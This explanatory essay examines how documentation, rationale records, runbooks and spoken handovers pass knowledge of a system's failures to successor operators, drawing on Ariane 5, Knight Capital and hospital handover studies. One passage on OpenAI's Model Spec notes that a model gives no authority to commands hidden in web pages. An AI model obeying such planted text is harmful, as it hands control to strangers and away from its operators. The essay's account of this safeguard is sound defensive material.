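Medicine has produced much of the recent research on readers, partly because clinicians have to act on the output of models that other people built. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* introduced the Model Facts label, a one-page sheet laid out like the product information for a drug. Its sections on uses, directions and warnings are meant to tell clinicians when to use a model's output and when not to.

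*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the mistake such a label is supposed to prevent. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment, but people used it to guide the choice of the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

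Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They showed everyone a model card, a Model Facts label and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for academic papers, all filled in for the same model. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most, but thought none of the three was sufficient. They praised the inclusion of limitations and inappropriate uses, though many of the AI experts said that developers often fill in these sections too vaguely. The study collected opinions from 16 volunteers, who all saw the documents in the same order, and did not test whether a better-liked document led to better decisions.

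Larger surveys can share this weakness. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* measured how comprehensible a label was by asking people whether they agreed that it was easy to understand, but someone who has misread a label can still agree.

### Why documents go unused

Length is the most obvious obstacle to reading documentation. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, of whom eight took part and eight declined for lack of time. Several participants said they or their colleagues would not have time to read up on a model. They also expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of AI for chest X-rays, one radiologist valued knowing which findings the software was weak at, while another asked the designers not to clutter the screen.

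Moving a warning from the document into the software may not solve the problem. Some AI experts suggested pop-ups that would appear when someone used a model outside its scope, but clinicians worried that people would stop reading them. Kim and colleagues cite a review that found doctors override more than 90% of alerts in decision-support software. Operators would probably heed a note beside the insurer's payment cap more often, because they would see it only when about to change the cap rather than many times a day.

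Many documents also try to serve several audiences at once. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the Dutch team's interviews, found that the AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it. Bogucka and colleagues describe similar findings about regulators and civil society organisations, whose decisions often require information other than the technical details in a datasheet. The problem should be smaller in a handover between operators, because the outgoing operator, unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, has done the successor's job and knows which decisions come up.

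Readers may understand a figure and still not know what to do with it. One clinician told Mingels and colleagues that he could work out what a performance measure meant each time but could not say whether the result was good. Others wanted to know at what point a model was reliable enough to base a treatment on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, has an interview guide that includes a question about what people are trying to decide when they look at an evaluation. The insurer's new operator might be trying to decide whether paying 300 claims an hour is safe, which a table of the fraud model's accuracy on past claims would not settle.

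A reader cannot ask a document a question. A few patients in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* preferred to hear about an AI tool from a clinician, partly because they thought some people would misinterpret a written label. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* cites interviews with 45 practitioners, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Clinicians in the Dutch interviews filled such gaps by experimenting with the tool. An operator can do the same with a test copy of a system, but experimenting with the insurer's live payments would be expensive.

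### Interactive and layered documents

One response is to make the documentation interactive. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan and colleagues, 2022) describes cards that let readers explore the documentation and try out the model. The idea suits a successor, who could run a batch of complicated claims through the insurer's fraud check and see what it missed. Thirty people thought aloud while using different versions of standard and interactive cards, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes such as understandability, scepticism and trust. Interviews like these can reveal how people reason about a card, but they do not measure how much more people understand. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they later cited this work as having shown that interactive cards support users' understanding better.

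A chatbot that answers questions about a system's documents would go further. *ReservoirChat* (2025) describes one built for a programming library and tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of 20 and one of 14. The developers decided against human evaluation, which they considered slow, costly and open to bias. Their test can show whether the chatbot picks the right answer to a question somebody has already written. But a successor, like the laser builders, may not know what to ask. An operator who thinks the cap is a leftover, for example, has no reason to ask about it.

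Layered documents, a simpler idea, put a summary first and let readers open more detail, as participants in the Dutch interviews asked. Bogucka and colleagues' card is a basic version, with a QR code for the full report. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tested a more elaborate version in a small pilot study. Participants favoured it over the alternative for understanding a task quickly, and 15 of 23 responses preferred a high level of detail. According to the study, these figures should not be treated as proof that people would work better with the card.

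That preference for detail seems to conflict with the success of Bogucka and colleagues' short card. Both findings could be true if people like having the detail available but work better from a summary, in which case layered documentation would suit them well. But layering depends on readers opening the lower layers when they need to, and neither study measured whether they do. Until someone measures this, known failure modes are safest in the top layer.

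### First-time users and successors

None of these studies followed a successor who took over a running system. Their participants were authors, people seeing a system or dataset for the first time, or people commenting on sample documents. Boyd's engineers came closest because they had to understand someone else's data without help from its creators, but they were planning a new project rather than maintaining a running system.

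The experiments also provide little evidence on three of the five conditions. The researchers gave participants finished documents, so the information was already recorded and delivered. No experiment tested whether people keep a document current, though the interviews with authors suggest that this would be hard. Nine of Heger and colleagues' 14 participants chose datasets that grow continuously, although datasheets were designed for data that rarely change. Boyd's and Bogucka's experiments mainly tested whether readers understood the information. The evidence on whether readers acted on it is thinner, consisting of what Boyd's engineers did in a planning exercise and what Kim's doctors said they would do.

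Successors might do better than these participants in some respects, because they have more than 25 minutes, can compare a document with the system's actual behaviour, and will have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. But a successor inherits a system that already seems to work, and so has a less obvious reason to read about it than someone deciding whether to adopt it. Successors may also need the information long after reading it. One Dutch clinician thought that doctors would remember a presentation about a model better if they could use the model the same day. The insurer's new operator might read about the fraud check in the first week and not think of raising the cap until the following year.

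## Can the reasons behind a design be written down for a successor?

The engineers of Ariane 5, a European rocket, reused guidance software from Ariane 4 and, with it, an assumption that nobody checked. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board chaired by Lions traced the loss to the conversion of one number.

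### The assumption behind Ariane 5's software

The rocket measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system. It carried two, one active and one as a backup, and both ran the same software. Part of that software aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this meant that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. A team did so in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed they did this because they thought it unwise to change something that worked well.

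The alignment software converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The code had no protection against this, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup stopped first and the active unit a fraction of a second later. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

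The designers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these variables either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed. But the board found no reference to the justification in the code, and it concluded that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. In his foreword, Lions praised the programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents.

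A clearer record might not have saved the rocket. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Still, a sentence such as "unprotected because horizontal velocity stays low in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight" would have given a reviewer something to compare with the new trajectory. The board thought a statement of the unit's limitations would have exposed the mismatch, as would a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data. It wanted to make such statements mandatory for critical equipment. It also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight code and its justification documents, and give those documents the same attention as the code. Reviewers were to judge the substance of the arguments instead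 of checking that verifications were done.

### Four ways to record a decision

A design-rationale record sets out a design decision, the alternatives the designers rejected, and their reasons. The oldest of the common formats is the issue-based information system (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel introduced in 1970. A team writes down an issue as a question, such as "How fast should the claims system pay?", then lists possible answers and the arguments for and against each. An argument often raises a new issue ("Could the fraud check run faster?"), which gets its own answers and arguments. In *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) describe the result as a network of issues, selected and rejected answers, and arguments, and they consider such documentation invaluable for maintenance. An IBIS network preserves a debate well, but a successor may have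 to read much of it to learn which arguments settled the issue.

Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC) shows the trade-offs behind a design. For each question, designers list the options and the criteria a good answer should meet, then draw a solid line where an option satisfies a criterion and a dotted line where it does not. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, had a group of software designers draw such a diagram for a device to make a gas jet safe. One option was to control the jet by software alone. A solid line connected it to low cost, because the designers thought software cheaper than hardware, and a dotted line connected it to the criterion that the device must not have transient memory problems. A successor could see from the diagram that fixing the memory problem would strengthen the case for software, but not that some of the designers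 disagreed about the cost.

Software teams now mostly use a shorter format, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard, a software architect, proposed it in 2011 as a page or two under five headings: title, context, decision, status and consequences. The team numbers the records and stores them with the code. If it later reverses a decision, it writes a new record and keeps the old one, marked as superseded. Nygard was thinking of a newcomer who comes across a puzzling decision and, without knowing the reason for it, can only accept or change it blindly. The insurer's new operator blindly changed a decision, while the engineers who spent $11 million trying to meet an obsolete requirement for the B61 bomb blindly accepted one.

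Those three formats record decisions one at a time. Leveson's intent specification covers a whole system in levels, from its purpose at the top, through design principles and required behaviour, down to code and operating procedures. Engineers can follow links between the levels, upwards from a design feature to find out why it exists or downwards from a goal to find out how the system meets it. Leveson's textbook chapter illustrates the format with TCAS, the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible collision. TCAS must protect aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. The specification lists the assumption behind this requirement, that commercial aircraft each fly at up to 600 knots. If faster aircraft came into service, an engineer could start from the assumption and trace every feature that relied on it. Nuclear plants keep comparable records, known as the design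 basis.

An intent specification would have suited Ariane 5, but it takes a lot of work and is hard to add to a finished system. An operator already running an AI system can more easily write a decision record for one setting at a time, starting with the settings a successor is most likely to change.

### A decision record for the payment cap

Here is such a record for the insurer's cap. It uses Nygard's headings and adds fields for evidence, alternatives and assumptions. All the figures are invented.

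| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Decision 14: limit automatic payments to 200 an hour |
| Status and owner | In force. The head of claims operations must approve any change |
| Context | The system exists to pay valid claims promptly. Its daily target counts closed claims, whether or not they were valid. When claims queue up, the fraud check spends less time on each file and misses more fraud |
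| Decision | The payment agent pays at most 200 claims an hour. The fraud check releases a claim only when the payment agent has room for it, so the cap also slows the check |
| Evidence | In a trial on settled claims, the check missed 4% of the fraudulent ones at 200 an hour and 11% at 300. Nobody tested the speeds in between |
| Alternatives rejected | No cap: too much missed fraud. A cap of 100: the check missed 3%, but honest customers waited a day longer. Slowing the fraud check directly: version 3 has no setting for this |
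| Assumptions | The fraud check runs version 3 of the model and flags claims that score 0.7 or more. At most one claim in ten is complicated. The intake agent's summaries keep their present form |
| Consequences | On busy days some valid claims wait until the next morning, and the dashboard reports a missed target |
| Reconsider when | Any assumption stops being true, the monthly audit finds that the check missed more than 5% of fraudulent claims, or a year has passed. Before raising the cap, repeat the trial at the new speed on recent claims |
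| Location | A comment beside the cap in the payment agent's settings links to this record |

The successor can use the evidence field to judge how well supported the number is. The first operators tested 200 and 300 but nothing in between, so 250 might be safe. A successor who wants more speed knows which test to run. The rejected alternatives are also useful. If version 4 of the fraud model has a speed setting, the successor can limit the fraud check itself and drop an awkward arrangement that made sense only for version 3.

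The entry on when to reconsider matters most, because it connects the assumptions with events that somebody can notice. The insurer could set an alert for the share of complicated claims. The form of the intake agent's summaries is harder to monitor, since it may change a little every week without anyone editing a setting, and a person would have to compare new summaries with old ones.

Some entries in an AI system's records will seem to explain little. For example, the first operators may have chosen a flagging score of 0.7 because it did best of the nine values they tried. They should record that reason, along with the other values and the test data, and not make up a better-sounding one. The successor can then repeat the search when the data changes.

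### Experiments with rationale records

People who change a design want information that ordinary documentation lacks. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) studied practising mechanical engineers as they modified existing designs and found that the usual drawings and specifications left out some of the information the engineers looked for.

Written records of the reasons behind a design can give a successor part of what they need. In 1996 Karsenty gave designers who were reusing an earlier design the documents explaining its decisions, and counted how many of their questions the documents answered. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, the documents answered 41%. They helped with questions about the reasons for decisions and the options open to the earlier team. The other 59% included questions about interfaces and how the design performed its functions, so by this account the records often failed because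 the designers were not asking about reasons. A successor needs documents that describe how the design works as well as records of the reasons for it. The 41% figure does not show whether the designers went on to make better decisions.

In *Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact?*, Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell (2000) tested a task closer to handover. They asked people to predict which parts of a software system a change would affect. According to Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, people with access to the reasons behind the design predicted better and faster, but only part of the improvement was statistically significant.

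Falessi and his colleagues then ran an experiment that resembles a change of operators more closely than anything in the research on model cards does. They told 50 master's students in Rome that the requirements for a hospital management system had changed and that its original designers had left and could not answer questions. Each student had to revisit two of the earlier team's decisions, one with a full record of the reasons and the other with only the outcome. The students then met in teams of five to review their decisions together.

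| | With the reasons | With the outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Time per decision, individuals | 11 min | 10 min |
| Time per decision, teams | 17 min | 19 min |

The records made both individuals and teams significantly more accurate and did not significantly affect how long they took. On one of the ten decisions, every student who had no record for it failed.

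Most of the large gap between the teams probably comes from the scoring, so the individual figures are the better guide. Each team decision combined five individual ones. If a team was right only when all five members were right, a 64% success rate for individuals would give teams a rate of 0.64⁵, or about 11%, which matches the observed rate. The same calculation for students with records gives 0.86⁵, or about 47%, against an observed 67%. The researchers excluded one team's data, so the observed team rates correspond to six teams out of nine with records and one out of nine in the other group.

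The format may also have made the task easier than it would be with an ordinary written explanation. In Falessi's method, a designer scores the importance of each goal and how well each option meets it, explains the scores, and computes an option's benefit as

benefit = Σ (importance of goal × how well the option meets it).

Suppose the insurer gave promptness an importance of 3 and avoiding fraudulent payments an importance of 5. Removing the cap might score 5 for promptness and 1 for avoiding fraud, a benefit of 3×5 + 5×1 = 20. A cap of 200 might score 4 on both, a benefit of 32, so keeping the cap is better. If a faster fraud check later raised the uncapped system's fraud score from 1 to 4, its benefit would rise to 35 and the insurer should remove the cap. A successor with this record has to revise only one number and redo the sum, although the scores are judgements.

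The students also had eleven hours of training, which few new operators could expect. The researchers counted a decision as correct if most participants chose it. They judged that this was also the most useful decision, but no real hospital tested whether they were right.

These experiments are promising, but there are few of them for a field that began in 1970. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of the field, found that many, if not most, of the field's research projects had received little or no empirical evaluation. *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, which reports a controlled experiment with ten experienced software architects, notes that very few studies show whether recording more reasons leads to better designs. The experiments with successors also all started from records that somebody had already written.

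### Why few people write them

Whoever records the reasons behind a design spends time now so that someone else can make a better decision later. Jonathan Grudin, a computer scientist, argued in 1988 that software for groups often fails because the people who do the extra work are not the ones who benefit. Operator turnover can remove any benefit to the author, who may have left the organisation before anyone opens the record.

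Falessi's experiment allows a rough estimate of when a record is worth the time it takes to write. During the training, participants took 17 minutes on average to write a record from scratch and three minutes to update one after the requirements changed. Having a record raised an individual's chance of a correct decision by 22 percentage points. Suppose a successor has a one in ten chance of ever revisiting a particular decision. Each record then prevents 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022 wrong decisions on average, so writing it saves time overall if a wrong decision wastes more than about 13 hours of work. By this estimate, the reason for the insurer's cap is well worth recording, because a mistake there means paying fraudulent claims for weeks, but the reason for the colour of a button on the claims form is not. The first operator, who has resigned and is working out a notice period, gains nothing from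 writing either record.

In Sutcliffe and Ryan's study, about twelve designers from one company had 20 minutes of instruction in the QOC record format and 15 minutes to apply it to the gas jet. Nearly a third of their discussion was about the notation, for instance whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Some of this was surely because the notation was new to them. But eight months later, none of the seven designers who replied to a follow-up had used QOC, and none expected to use it again. They thought it took too much time for the benefit, and management had not pushed them to adopt it.

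Most of these designers worked on new versions of existing software, and they told the researchers that they had little occasion to record design choices when they reused a design. Ariane 5 is a strong argument against this view. Its engineers also reused a design that worked, but the explanation of why it had worked on the old rocket was missing.

In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues consider a complete record of a design's reasons too onerous for regular industrial use, because it is not cost-effective to write, maintain or read. They propose recording only what is needed. The Ariane board's finding about obscured assumptions supports them, since unimportant records make important ones harder to find. For an AI system, a reasonable rule would be to require a record for any setting that limits what the system may do, and for any choice that looks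 odd or wasteful to someone who does not know the reason. An organisation can also refuse to approve a change until its author has written the record, so that the author needs the record as well as the successor.

### Naur's objection

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur argued that even complete documentation would not fully convey a program's "theory", by which he meant what its builders are able to do. They can explain how each part relates to the world outside the program and why it is the way it is, and they can see how a requested feature resembles things the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce this last ability to rules, because there is no general criterion for when two situations are similar. If so, nobody can write it down completely either.

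Naur supported the argument with a case. One group of programmers had built a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the builders. Several of its proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation explained at length, and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The builders spotted the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the builders' help, Naur found the original structure still visible but made useless by the additions. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can revive it from documents alone. He thought new programmers should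 learn by working alongside people who have the theory, and that if no such people are left, a new team would often do better to discard the code and start again.

The compiler case shows only that the documents were insufficient, which is a weaker conclusion than Naur's. Nobody compared the second group with one that had no documents, which might have done far worse. Alistair Cockburn, a software methodologist who reprinted Naur's essay in his book *Agile Software Development*, accepted most of the argument but concluded that documentation should help the next team build a good theory of its own, for instance by describing the main ideas and the purpose of each major part. Falessi's students are also evidence against the strong version of Naur's claim, because they never met the original designers and still made better decisions when they had the reasons in writing. But their decisions were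 small and self-contained, whereas the compiler's structure decayed through years of changes, each of which may have looked sensible on its own.

Trained models complicate the argument further. By Naur's standard, even the people who trained the insurer's fraud model have no full theory of it, since none of them chose its millions of numerical values or could explain why any of them is what it is. They do have a theory of the system around the model: what the cap protects against, why the agents run in that order, and which kinds of claim cause trouble. Much of this would fit in decision records. If the new team discarded the system and started again, as Naur advised, it would gain its own theory but have to rediscover the weakness with rushed claims, probably by paying some fraudulent ones. Where the outgoing operators are still available, Naur's argument is a good reason to have the successor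 make a few real changes under their supervision while consulting the records.

### Published specifications of model behaviour

Some AI developers publish the intent behind a model in much more detail than a model card allows. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic released a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The developers use these documents to train models and to inform the public, but successors can also read them as rationale records because both explain many of their rules.

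The Model Spec connects rules to the dangers they address. OpenAI names three kinds of risk: a model may pursue the wrong goal, make a mistake in carrying out a task, or follow a harmful instruction. For example, a model pursues the wrong goal if it deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up a desktop. Under the "chain of command", OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from the company that builds a product on the model, and then those from the product's users. Text that the model comes across, such as a web page, has no authority by default, so a stranger cannot take control of the model by hiding a command in a page.

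Model cards have no field for rejected alternatives, but Anthropic's constitution describes one. Anthropic considered training an AI to care only about obeying an outside source, such as the company or the document itself. It decided against this partly because an AI that stopped obeying in some situation would have no other values to fall back on. The constitution also explains why Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that does not serve the person, might learn that covering itself matters more than helping.

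Both documents are much weaker as records of a model's failures. They describe the behaviour the developers want, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully match it. An operator who sees a model depart from the specification can at least tell that its developer did not intend this. Robillard's developers often could not tell whether their own software's behaviour was intended.

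The larger limitation for a handover is that each specification covers a model used by thousands of organisations, and the people who wrote it cannot know what any of them is trying to achieve. If the insurer built its payment agent on Claude, the constitution would explain why the agent should not deceive customers, but not why it may make only 200 payments an hour.

The constitution makes it easier for a company to leave out its reasons. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a company's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, whether or not the company states one. Its example is an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A sensible new employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays, and Claude should give the airline the same benefit of the doubt. Because the assistant works without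 an explanation, a company can run an agent for years on instructions that nobody has justified in writing, and the agent's good behaviour will not show that the reasons are missing. The insurer would still have to write down its reasons, either in a decision record or in a context file, the text that an agent reads before it starts work.

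## Do runbooks and handover briefings pass on known failures?

The insurer's decision record helps an operator who is thinking about changing the payment cap. An operator who has just learned that fraud is getting through needs instructions first, which runbooks provide, and explanations later. If the outgoing operator is still available, a spoken briefing can also pass on known failures. Hospitals and process plants have studied such briefings for decades.

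### A runbook for missed fraud

A runbook entry usually covers one kind of fault. A complete entry has six parts: a trigger for opening it, steps for diagnosing the cause, an action, a check that the action worked, a way to undo the action (rollback), and the person to call if these steps fail (escalation). Cloud companies call these entries troubleshooting guides. *TSG Suggester* (2026) lists a guide's contents as symptoms, diagnostic queries, mitigation steps and an escalation path, with no rollback.

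Here is an invented entry for the claims system.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monthly audit finds that the fraud check missed more than 5% of fraudulent claims |
| Diagnosis | 1. Is the payment cap still 200 an hour? 2. Is the fraud check still on version 3, with a flagging score of 0.7? 3. Were more than one in ten claims complicated? 4. Do the intake agent's summaries still look like the saved examples? |
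| Action | If someone has changed a setting, change it back. Otherwise, lower the cap to 100 |
| Check | Investigators audit the next week's payments. The check should miss no more than 5% of the fraud |
| Rollback | If the lower cap has made no difference, restore the old one, so that honest customers do not wait for nothing, and escalate |
| Escalation | The head of claims operations, who can stop automatic payments. Call at once if the check missed more than 10% |

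A new operator could follow this entry on their first day, which is its great strength, but they wouldn't learn from it that the fraud check misses more fraud when it is rushed. Once the audit figures improved, the entry would give them no reason not to raise the cap to 300 to clear the backlog. A link to the decision record would help.

A bigger problem is that people open a runbook after something has gone wrong. The operator who lifted the cap in the original example thought everything was fine, so they would not have read this entry until after the next audit, when the insurer had already paid weeks of fraudulent claims. The entry helps an operator recover from a known failure but does little to stop them from causing it.

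The diagnosis also covers only the causes the first operators thought of. If fraudsters learned to split one large claim into several small ones, the answers to all four questions would be reassuring. The operator would lower the cap, see no improvement and call the head of claims operations, who would have no instructions either.

### Troubleshooting guides at Microsoft

Microsoft had more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides by 2022. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used click records to find which ones engineers opened during incidents. In four months, engineers opened about 4,800 guides, using 47% of them for at least two incidents and six of them for more than 100 incidents each. Guides are evidently useful for recurring faults. Only 30 were linked to an outage, the most severe kind of incident. Shetty and colleagues put this down to outages being rarer and needing deeper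 analysis.

Engineers took about 13 hours on average to deal with a serious incident when they opened a guide, and about 19 hours when they did not. Shetty and colleagues conclude that guides significantly reduce effort, but the comparison cannot show this because a fault that already has a guide is probably a familiar one, which engineers might have fixed faster anyway. The paper's figures for outages also contradict its text, giving 36 hours for incidents with a guide and two hours for those without. These two numbers are probably swapped, since the overall averages make sense only the other way round.

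Company policy prevented the researchers from publishing the number of incidents, so nobody outside Microsoft can work out how often an incident had a guide. But in an internal survey, developers picked the quality and coverage of guides as the worst of 19 aspects of being on call. Shetty and colleagues also sorted 428 comments that engineers had left on guides. About 32% concerned missing information, 13% broken links, 11% incorrect content, 7% empty pages and 7% outdated content. People mostly comment when something annoys them, so these percentages don't show how common each problem is across all guides. Outdated content probably accounts for more than 7% of the comments, because broken links and commands that no longer work are often signs of it.

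Other work on cloud services points to similar weaknesses. *FixItFlow* (2026), which proposes generating guides from past incidents, cites earlier research that found guides were often insufficient in severe incidents. *TSG Suggester* cites a study in which engineers spent a substantial part of each incident looking for the right guide. Of the five conditions, cloud companies do well on recording known failures and much less well on keeping the information current and delivering it.

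### Guides that AI agents carry out

If software follows a guide's instructions, nobody has to find and read the guide under pressure. In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) first checked whether existing guides were good enough for software to follow. Two researchers and two engineers reviewed 92 frequently used guides from nine Microsoft teams line by line. The largest group of defects, 37%, concerned clarity, such as a step that didn't describe the action or a condition that nobody could measure. Another 27% concerned database queries, often because the writer had left in fixed values such as a time range. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation, and noted that most of the defects would trouble human readers too.

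StepFly maps the steps of a troubleshooting guide and assigns AI agents to carry them out. In a test on 15 guides and 80 past incidents, StepFly running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the right path to the right diagnosis about 94% of the time. A simpler agent using the same guides and model did so 71% of the time, and often stopped partway or wrote faulty queries.

Experienced engineers had rewritten all 15 guides before the test, so the 94% may not hold for the guides that a successor typically inherits. Engineers also still have to make the repair after a correct diagnosis. StepFly mainly reads logs and other data, and engineers review its conclusions before they change anything. Mao and colleagues report that a prototype in daily use has cut the median time to deal with an incident by about 34%, but they do not describe how they made the comparison.

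When Mao and colleagues tried to speed up the guides, they found that the guides did not record which checks depended on the results of others. One guide for drops in a service's availability had engineers check for known errors, then for recent code changes, and finally for trouble in another service that the first one relied on. The last check found the cause in about 73% of the incidents. Running the checks at the same time would be faster, but only if none of them needed another's results, so Mao and colleagues had to work out the dependencies with the engineers. If those engineers had left, their successors would have had to keep an inefficient order or change it without knowing whether it mattered.

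Agents also need their own runbooks. Amazon Web Services' *Operational practices for agentic AI systems* advises teams to keep runbooks up to date with the agents they describe. It lists as a common problem that teams write runbooks once and never revisit them, even as the agents' behaviour changes. This is vendor advice without measurements, but it is consistent with the complaints at Microsoft.

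### Knight Capital

Rolling back a system is only safe if the earlier version is safe. On 1 August 2012, the US share broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading, and an attempted rollback made things worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

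The trouble began in Knight's order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending smaller orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was filled.

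In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had previously switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. The router generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

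Knight's staff had some warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. To understand them, staff would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, and the company had stopped using it nine years earlier.

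Staff then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working. This left the old code on those servers, so incoming orders with the reused flag started Power Peg there too.

Removing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults, and a general-purpose runbook might well have recommended it. At Knight, this stopped being safe when the flag took on a new meaning, because the old code still used it to start Power Peg. A note beside the flag, such as "this used to start Power Peg, so remove Power Peg before using it", might have led someone to question the rollback.

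The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and formal rules for approving changes exist partly to ensure such checks. The SEC also found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such a rule is the best entry a runbook can have for unforeseen faults, because an operator can follow it without knowing the cause. The insurer's version might be "If you cannot explain a jump in payments within 15 minutes, stop automatic payments."

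Knight had learned too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only the exact problem from recurring. Runbooks tend to grow in the same way, by one entry per incident, so a long runbook may record a system's past failures without helping operators much with the next one.

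The Knight case shows what can happen when the people running a system do not know what an old component does. It does not prove that a departure caused the loss, because the SEC blamed missing controls rather than staff turnover. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### Structured spoken handover in hospitals

In a spoken handover, the successor can ask questions. Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, and handover errors can harm patients within hours. Many hospitals now use a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (knowing what might go wrong and planning for it), and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what they have heard so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

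The insurer could adapt this by having the outgoing operator start with the system's condition ("stable, but the fraud check is close to its limit"), then describe the system, list unfinished work, and explain what might go wrong and what to do about it. Finally, the new operator would explain why the cap is there. If they said "to be on the safe side", the outgoing operator would know that they had not understood the reason.

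*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of I-PASS in nine hospitals. Besides the format, the programme included training in communication, senior doctors who observed handovers, and a campaign to keep the new habits going. The researchers searched actively for medical errors before and after the change. They also examined printed handover documents, listened to recordings of handovers, and timed what doctors did.

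According to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*, the study ran from 2011 to 2013 in paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada, with 36 to 182 trainee doctors each. Over 10,740 admissions, the error rate fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients that better care would have avoided, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The Hospitalist reports that the programme did not significantly change how long handovers took.

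These results are stronger than anything available for model cards or runbooks, because the researchers measured harm as well as the quality of the documents. But Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026), a vendor's summary, points out that the study compared the same hospitals before and after, with no randomisation and no concurrent control group. Anything else that improved over those two years could account for some of the drop. The hospitals also introduced the whole programme at once, so nobody knows how much the format contributed, or how much an organisation would gain by copying only the easiest part, the five headings on a form.

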